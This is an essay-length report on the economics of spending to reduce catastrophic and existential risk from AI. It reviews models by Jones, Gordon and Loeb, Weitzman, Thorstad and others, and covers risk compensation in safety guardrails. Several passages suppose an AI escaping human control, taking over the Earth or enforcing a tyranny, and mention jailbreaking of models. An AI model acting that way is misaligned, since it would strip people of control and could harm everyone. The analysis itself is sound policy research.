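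A measure that works may still not be worth keeping, either because a cheaper one does the same job or because attacks would have to be implausibly frequent for its benefits to match its cost. Both reasons apply to most of the air marshals' budget. If more than two hijackings a year would succeed in the absence of security, then screeners, passengers and locked doors should be foiling such attempts regularly. A long period with few serious attempts would be evidence for cutting the marshals, unless their supporters could show that security was deterring other attempts.

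In 2017 the Government Accountability Office criticised the agency that runs airport security for having no coherent system for analysing the cost and effectiveness of its measures, according to the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough*. It also found that the agency could not evaluate how much its measures deterred attacks. An agency without such evidence will have difficulty justifying either a cut or an increase in spending.

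The absence of nuclear or biological attacks is not enough to justify cutting a programme against them, because decades would usually pass without one even if the risk were dangerously high. Officials can test whether the programme works, for example by hiding radioactive samples in cargo and counting how many the detectors find. If the detectors miss nearly all the samples and nobody can improve the detectors, the money should go to another defence, even though the risk of a nuclear attack is as high as before.

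## How much to spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk

After 2001, American officials kept adding security measures without evidence that they were worth their cost, and governments could repeat the mistake with AI. To set a sensible budget, governments need to estimate how much people would give up to avoid a catastrophe and how much the spending would reduce the risk.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by cutting back on ordinary activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

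Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. He uses it to suggest treating an AI catastrophe as a risk of death to people alive today and valuing it as governments value other such risks. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this is roughly 5% of GDP a year. That is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

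### Jones's two-period model

In the model, a typical person has income y during a first period of about ten years. The person spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies, and it falls as x rises. The rest of the person's life is worth V to anyone who survives. The best x maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future. Spending one more dollar costs u′(c), the satisfaction that this dollar would have bought. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x)βV. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

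u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. If the right-hand side is smaller even when x is zero, the person should spend nothing. Jones rewrites the condition using s, the share of income that goes to reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. The terms multiply, so if η is zero, even a 20% risk justifies no spending.

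### What the optimal share depends on

For fuller estimates, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
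|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

The best level of spending rises with the size of the risk throughout this range. As spending becomes more effective, the best level first rises from 7.2% to 15.8%, then falls to 12.5% because less money is needed to remove most of the avoidable risk. The risk that no spending can remove doesn't affect the best level, although it makes up 0.5 of the 0.67 percentage points of risk that remain in the baseline.

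Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs, no spending was justified, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high given Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of consumption for ten years, or about $88,000, to lower the chance of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000. The March 2025 draft seems to measure income in decades but the value of life in years, which makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost.

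When both are measured in years, the baseline justifies no spending, and the first three shares in the table apply to risks ten times as large. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones's case for very large budgets holds if the AI researchers in the survey are right about the risk, but not if the risk is 1% and spending works as he assumes.

Spending may reduce the risk much more than the baseline assumes, at least at first. On the baseline assumptions, the first $30 billion, about 0.1% of American GDP, would prevent about 1,200 expected American deaths, a benefit worth $12 billion. If the spending were ten times as effective, the benefit would be $120 billion, well above its cost even with a 1% risk. Nobody has good evidence about which estimate is closer to the truth.

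In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much society would pay to enjoy the benefits of advanced AI with no existential risk. They find that even at the computer scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk, society would pay at least 10% of consumption every year forever. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure is the value of perfect protection, so it is an upper limit on a sensible budget.

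### Current spending

Philanthropists gave very roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025. About $400 million of this came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Funders' plans for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, though some of that money passes through more than one funder and some is for related work such as biosecurity. By comparison, 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion.

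Companies also pay for safety work, but their accounts rarely show how much. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the percentage doesn't measure its total safety effort.

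The figure is still well below some earlier targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they are not directly comparable.

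Even if companies spent ten times as much on safety as philanthropists did in 2025, the total would be about 0.02% of American GDP. Such a small budget makes it more likely that funders have missed good opportunities, but they still have to find them.

### Where the next dollar should go

The main rule is to put the next dollar where it prevents the most expected harm. Economists call the fall in the probability of harm that it buys the marginal risk reduction. Suppose that two programmes cost the same, and that either of the catastrophes they address would kill a billion people:

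| Programme | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control of an AI | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 million |
| Stopping an AI-designed virus | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.15 percentage points | 1.5 million |

The virus programme is the better use of the money, although the risk of losing control is fifty times the virus risk at the start and almost two hundred times at the end. A funder would choose wrongly by always funding work on the largest remaining risk, or by refusing to fund the virus programme because the remaining 0.05% chance of a billion deaths is still alarming.

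A large remaining risk can still be a sign that more work would help if few people have worked on it, because they probably haven't made the easiest improvements yet. For example, the time UK AISI's testers needed to jailbreak some models rose rapidly, which suggests that developers had easy improvements left to make. But if many capable people have already worked on the risk and it is still large, it may be hard to reduce.

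The size of the remaining risk also affects the value of research. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of discovering a cheap way to halve a risk. It would reduce the 10% risk by an average of 0.25 percentage points, more than either programme in the table, but the 0.2% risk by only 0.005 points. Funders may therefore be right to buy immediate protection against the smaller risk and research on the larger one.

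### A ceiling on security spending, with exceptions

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, 2002) examines how much a company should spend to protect its information. The answer depends on the breach function, which gives the probability of a successful attack at each level of spending. For two broad classes of breach function, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

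One of their classes has the same exponential shape as Jones's removable risk. Let E be the expected loss without protection, z the spending, and k the rate at which spending reduces the risk. The company wants to minimise its total cost:

z + E e^(−kz)

The minimum is where kE e^(−kz) = 1, so z = ln(kE)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kE)/(kE), which is at most 1/e, or 36.8%. The number kE is the loss that the first dollar of protection prevents.

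| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best spending, share of expected loss |
|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% |
| $2 | 35% |
| $2.72 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

As in Jones's model, very effective protection needs a smaller budget than moderately effective protection. Gordon and Loeb also pointed out that a company may do best to neglect its most vulnerable information if protecting it would cost too much.

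The 37% limit does not hold for every breach function. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed one for which a company should spend half of its expected loss on security. After slightly relaxing Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, he found others for which the share can be arbitrarily close to 100%. This can happen when protection does little until it is almost complete. If a $9 million barrier would remove a $10 million expected loss and half a barrier would achieve nothing, the company should spend the $9 million, or 90% of its expected loss.

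The calculation also covers only the company's own losses. An AI company that would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe has no financial reason to count the trillions that everyone else would lose, so even a rational company would spend too little. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### Losses too large to average

All these calculations need an expected loss, but in 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that for some catastrophes it might not be finite. Scientists have limited data about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they are uncertain even about how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can produce a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

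Suppose there is a 1% chance that people's consumption falls by half, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before. In the utility function Jones uses, the harm roughly doubles with each halving. Each step therefore adds about as much expected harm as the last, and the total grows without limit. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be finite. No realistic amount of data could reliably distinguish these two cases, because they differ in events nobody has observed. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem, since it would justify paying almost anything to reduce the risk.

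William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires a utility function in which harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would give up nearly all their income to avoid any chance of total ruin, however tiny, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus also argued that climate disaster would happen only if several things went wrong together, including a failure to change course as the evidence of danger grew.

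The first reply works well for AI if the calculation counts only people alive today. Valuing all 8 billion of them at $10 million each gives a finite loss of $80 quadrillion, so avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $80 billion. The reply about changing course is less convincing, because a powerful AI might cause a catastrophe before people had time to learn from smaller warnings. Weitzman's argument shows that even with a finite loss, the result can depend almost entirely on the probability assigned to the worst outcomes, and that probability is usually the least reliable number in the calculation.

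### Several catastrophes at once

Governments usually assess one project at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that this can fail when society faces several catastrophes that are each expensive to prevent. Paying for one project makes people poorer, so paying for the next is a greater sacrifice. People would therefore pay less to avert all the catastrophes than the sum of what they would pay to avert each one alone.

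For example, one version of their model has three equally bad catastrophes and uses Jones's utility function. In this version, people would permanently give up 20% of their consumption to avert any one of the catastrophes, and averting each costs 18% of the consumption that is left.

| Catastrophes averted | Most that people would pay | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Two | 33.3% | 32.8% |
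| Three | 42.9% | 44.9% |

Each project is worth its cost when assessed alone, but doing all three leaves people worse off than doing none. The best choice is to do just one, because the second adds less benefit than it costs. This problem almost disappears when projects cost a tiny share of income, so governments can safely assess most current AI safety programmes separately, but not a plan to spend 15.8% of GDP.

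Risks interact in another way if each catastrophe in the earlier example would kill everyone. The virus programme would then help only if people also kept control of AI, and the chance of that is 90%. Its benefit would fall from 0.15 to 0.135 percentage points, still more than the 0.1 points from the other programme.

### What governments should pay for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more even if they give no weight to distant generations. They propose that the United States spend less than $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Their calculation has five steps:

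1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk at about 1.85% over the decade.
2. They assume that the package cuts this risk by 0.1 percentage points.
3. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
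4. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits would exceed its costs even if only those people were counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

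The 0.1 points is a judgement about what the measures would achieve, with no record of similar programmes to support it. But the package would break even at about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the estimated risk, so the conclusion would hold despite a fairly large error. A bigger weakness is that the total combines very different measures. Most of the money would go to biological defences, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, the AI share would pay for itself if it had a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. That seems easy to believe for well-chosen research, but the package's total cannot show that any particular grant is worthwhile.

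Their case for biological defences is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley contrast this approach with a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important. They think voters would reject such a policy because it could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

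### Prevention, recovery and delay

Spending can make a catastrophe less likely or, by helping people recover, less severe. The two can be equally valuable if people can survive and rebuild. For example, halving a pandemic's deaths with stockpiled vaccines prevents as much expected harm as halving the chance of the pandemic. Spending on recovery helps much less if an AI kills everyone or takes permanent control. Shulman and Thornley suggest refuges where survivors could preserve the means to rebuild civilisation, but they expect these to do little for most people alive today. They therefore want governments to spend only as much on refuges as present voters are willing to pay.

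Delaying the deployment of an AI also postpones its benefits. Suppose a new model would add 3% to American GDP, or about $2,550 per person in a year, and prevent one in 50 deaths through better medicine. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered each American's risk of dying in a catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve that. But if developers learned nothing during that year, the delay would only postpone the danger.

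Gan compares two ways for an AI company to shift more computing power to safety. In the model, the company initially uses 50% of its computing power for research on more capable AI, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety. Shifting computing power from serving customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Shifting it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also prolongs the danger at each stage and makes customers wait longer for the finished AI.

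In the main scenario, safety work concentrated early in development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and deprives customers of the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting figures are assumptions, so these results illustrate the trade-off but don't predict the risk at any real company.

Slowing capability research is the cheaper choice when customers could use little of the computing power that the finished project would free, or when capability research already takes a very large share of computing power. Gan calculates that the second condition holds for one leading company. According to its 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful rival, so Gan limits the delay to 12 months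 in the model. If the rival would release an equally dangerous AI, the delay could cost the company's customers a great deal while protecting almost nobody.

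## Two arguments that remaining risk undermines safety work

All these budgets are based on the assumption that lowering the risk of a catastrophe is worth something. Some philosophers think it is worth far more than any budget could reflect, because without a catastrophe humanity might survive for millions of years. Two arguments against this view are based on the remaining risk. According to the first, preventing a catastrophe is worth much less if another is likely to follow. According to the second, safety measures can make the eventual catastrophe worse.

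### A future with constant risk

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and in every century humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

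v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the rest of the future, which add up to v/r.
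3. The programme is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is then worth fifty centuries. Both cuts are worth a tenth of a century. When the risk is high, there is more to prevent, but something else will probably kill the people saved soon afterwards.

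If the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a year when it is 20%.

Many supporters of work on existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that even a tiny reduction has astronomical value. In this model, however, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth only a trillionth of a century. If ten billion people live in a century, the reduction is worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

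A tenth of a century of human existence is still an enormous benefit. The journal version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, accepts that some safety work may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley argue.

### Growing value and permanent cuts

Future centuries may be better than this one, or have more people in them. If the Nth century is N times as valuable as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If the Nth century is N² times as valuable, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 times. Growth makes safety work more valuable, but it also widens the gap between the value of that work in a dangerous world and in a fairly safe one.

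A programme could also reduce the risk in every century, for example by founding an institution that lasts. Its value is f/(1 − f) × v/r. At 20% risk per century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth 0.56 centuries, more than five times as much as a cut that lasts one century. A permanent cut of 90% would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is worth only 45 centuries, and Thorstad does not count that value as astronomical.

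### If the danger passes

The result changes completely if the risk later falls to a very low level. Many people who consider today's risk high expect this. They think humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people have powerful technology but have not yet learned to control it.

Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and a much lower s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

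fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The second term is the benefit from the safe period. It is the added chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of a safe future. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like this one.

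| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(The text of both versions gives 160 centuries for a two-century period and a later risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 16.)

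Safety work therefore has very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on protection. If it lasts a year, the chance of survival is about 4 in 10³⁶, and enjoying the remaining time makes more sense.

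### Reasons to expect lasting safety

Ord calls the goal "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that the yearly risk must keep falling or be stable and extremely low, but need not be zero.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, as a child does, by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk. He argues that if countries became united enough to protect everyone's interests instead of only their own, a country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be below seven. These factors are far smaller than the 2,000-fold reduction needed to bring risk from 20% to 0.01%.

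Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, technology that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

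Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. A hostile AI that could take over the Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, has more specific reasons for thinking that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. *Duration of the time of perils* (Pablo) lists them: cheap detection and sterilisation could stop epidemics, local production could recover quickly from a disruption, and AI systems that share human goals could block dangerous ones and enforce treaties for billions of years.

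Thorstad sets the argument about AI aside in a footnote because it raises too many other questions. This leaves a large gap, since many people who fear AI expect it either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer. They can consistently believe that the risk is high now and will be low later. But they need reasons to expect a protective AI, and an AI that could enforce treaties forever could also enforce a tyranny.

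### How likely lasting safety has to be

Even if lasting safety is improbable, it may be likely enough to matter. Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future makes the expected value very high. Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the collider, where a small chance that the safety argument was wrong mattered more than the risk estimated in that argument.

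By the table's figures, someone who sees a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% should value the programme at 1.6 centuries from that possibility alone, 16 times its value under constant risk. If the later risk is one in a million, that value rises to 160 centuries.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that 1% may be far too generous. A time of perils produces huge values only if four claims are all true: the risk is now 10–20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low without exception for a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that all four together deserve a probability of one in 100,000, let alone 1%. People can invent any number of extreme futures, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them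 must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. He adds that supporters often answer other objections the same way, and each answer reduces the expected value further.

Chappell replied in the comments that eternal carols are far less credible than a time of perils. He argued that showing a hypothesis to be "probably false", the phrase in Thorstad's 2022 abstract, does not show that it can be ignored. He is right, but the 1% still needs an argument to support it.

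A better reply is that the risk can fall gradually. Toby Crisford, one of Chappell's readers, first objected that a very long future requires implausibly tiny risks in later centuries, but he withdrew the objection when he realised that a slow decline is enough. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after that, and so on, always 20% divided by the number of the century. Extinction is still certain eventually, but humanity would survive an average of about 68,000 of the next million centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add about 1,700 centuries to that average.

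This example assumes that the decline continues for a hundred million years, which nobody can know. But the assumption is less arbitrary than it looks, because each century of survival would be evidence that the risk had fallen. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to consider a billion years of human survival either very likely or very unlikely.

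*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that people might create immense value in a short time, even if they never became safe. That possibility would make reaching such a future more urgent, but it is at least as speculative as lasting safety.

Formal replies to Thorstad are rare. Mathers (2025) asked for one in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. One participant in the discussion said that most of the few researchers who had worked on the question had moved on to AI. Another pointed to a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which concludes that the case for focusing on the far future may depend either on plausible but uncertain facts or on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities. That seems right, and it means that a safety programme justified only by the far future has a much weaker case than one that also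 protects people alive today.

### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work can have negative value, which it never does in Thorstad's models. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but cannot prevent the fall, so giving it to her could mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

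Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they delay the failure while AI keeps improving.
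4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Suppose that a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people and that this number grows by 20% a year. If the yearly chance of failure is h, the first failure kills an average of

10,000h / (1 − 1.2(1 − h))

people. This comes to 12,500 when h is 50%. A safeguard that halves h to 25% doubles the average to 25,000.

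Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They limit its scope to exclude cases like sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

The obvious reply is that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They give three reasons to doubt this:

- Bottlenecking means that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power. This limits how reliable it can become.
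- The perfection barrier is the difficulty of removing the last errors. Hitting the centre of a dartboard takes much more control than hitting the board, while a powerful system can do great damage without any precision.
- Equilibrium fluctuation is a problem even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger. The balance will shift at random, and a brief period in which the danger is ahead will do more damage the later it comes.

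These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not make failure certain. A fixed limit on reliability makes it certain only if people keep running the dangerous system forever. The fluctuation argument assumes that safety and danger are evenly matched. Suppose safety starts five steps ahead and its lead grows or shrinks by one step each year. If both are equally likely, the lead will eventually disappear. If the lead grows 60% of the time, the chance that it ever disappears is 13%. In another paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four "survival stories", including two in which AI stops advancing.

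### Whether the first failure is the one that matters

The argument depends on measuring safety by the size of the first failure, which makes sense only if AI development stops after that failure. If people instead repair the AI after each failure and continue developing it, the safeguard in the example reduces the average death toll over ten years from about 130,000 to about 65,000 by cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 25%, even though it makes the first failure worse.

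Cappelen and colleagues accept that minimising the first disaster is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and people can save only the village. If they save it, the first disaster will be the destruction of the town, which is much worse, but they should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI catastrophe is not certain, as the later attacks are in this example, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

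That reply assumes that people would learn a lot from a small failure. Yet Cappelen and colleagues also argue that bottlenecks keep people from learning quickly enough from failures to make AI safer. If they are right, letting a small failure happen achieves little. If people do learn quickly, they can also learn from tests and near misses, as airlines do, without a failure that kills 10,000 people. The argument is strongest if only a real disaster would persuade governments to stop.

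The premise that later failures are worse is plausible for AI in general, but some safeguards also make failures less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall. They also don't object to ordinary measures to limit damage, such as antiviral drugs, unless these speed up AI development. In the example, a safeguard that halves both the chance of failure and the deaths from each failure leaves the average toll of the first failure at 12,500. If it reduces the deaths any further, that average falls and the safeguard passes even their test.

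Delay also gives researchers time. Halving the yearly chance of failure doubles the average wait, from two years to four. If research in those two extra years more than halves the damage a failure would do, the delay is worthwhile. Such a reduction is much more plausible if AI also improves more slowly during the delay.

The premise that safety measures let AI become more powerful does not hold for a pause in development, which would keep AI at its current level. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked pausing, which he considered the main safety proposal. Another thought the argument applied to his own work on alignment, but added that companies seem to be rushing ahead even without promising safety methods. If so, withholding those methods would not slow the companies down, and AI would become just as powerful without them.

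### Risk compensation

A milder version of the argument, which is easier to test, is that people may use a dangerous technology more, or less carefully, because a safeguard makes it seem safer. Researchers call this risk compensation. If a safeguard cuts the harm per use by a fraction g, and use then rises by a fraction g/(1 − g), total harm stays the same.

| Cut in harm per use | Increase in use that cancels it |
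|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% (twice the use) |
| 90% | 900% (ten times the use) |
| 99% | 9,900% (a hundred times the use) |

Most of the evidence comes from road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that American law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that changes in driving and other offsetting effects had cancelled nearly all of that benefit.

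Later research on seat belts found much less compensation. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws. When the share of people wearing belts rose by ten percentage points, deaths among people in cars fell by about 1.35%. The fall was well below the government's estimate, but they found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which would be expected if belts made drivers more careless.

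Antilock brakes are a clearer case of full compensation. Gerald Wilde's book *Target Risk* (1994) describes a trial in Munich in which only some of a company's taxis had the brakes. The taxis had 747 accidents over three years. Those with antilock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively.

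The evidence on naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is divided. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found that American laws widening access to it did not reduce opioid deaths, while Daniel Rees and colleagues found that such laws reduced them by about a tenth. People clearly do take more risks in response to some safeguards, but this compensation does not usually cancel a safeguard's whole benefit, and estimates of how much people compensate depend heavily on the method.

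James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) suggests that people compensate for a safeguard by taking more risk if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have a reason to take more risk, and if nobody tightly controls their behaviour. A driver who wears a seat belt gains little from driving faster. An AI company knows exactly which safeguards it has, earns more by releasing a stronger model to more people, and mostly decides for itself when to do so. It may therefore compensate more than drivers do.

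Claude Fable 5 illustrates the problem, because its guardrails were the reason Anthropic released it to the public, whereas it released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. If guardrails stop 99% of harmful requests, they reduce total harm only if the release leads to less than a hundred times as many such requests. The increase could easily be larger than that, because a group of vetted organisations includes very few attackers. The harm may still be small if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and the public also gains a useful model. But to assess the total harm, a company needs to estimate how many more attackers will be able to try, as well as the share of harmful requests its filter blocks.
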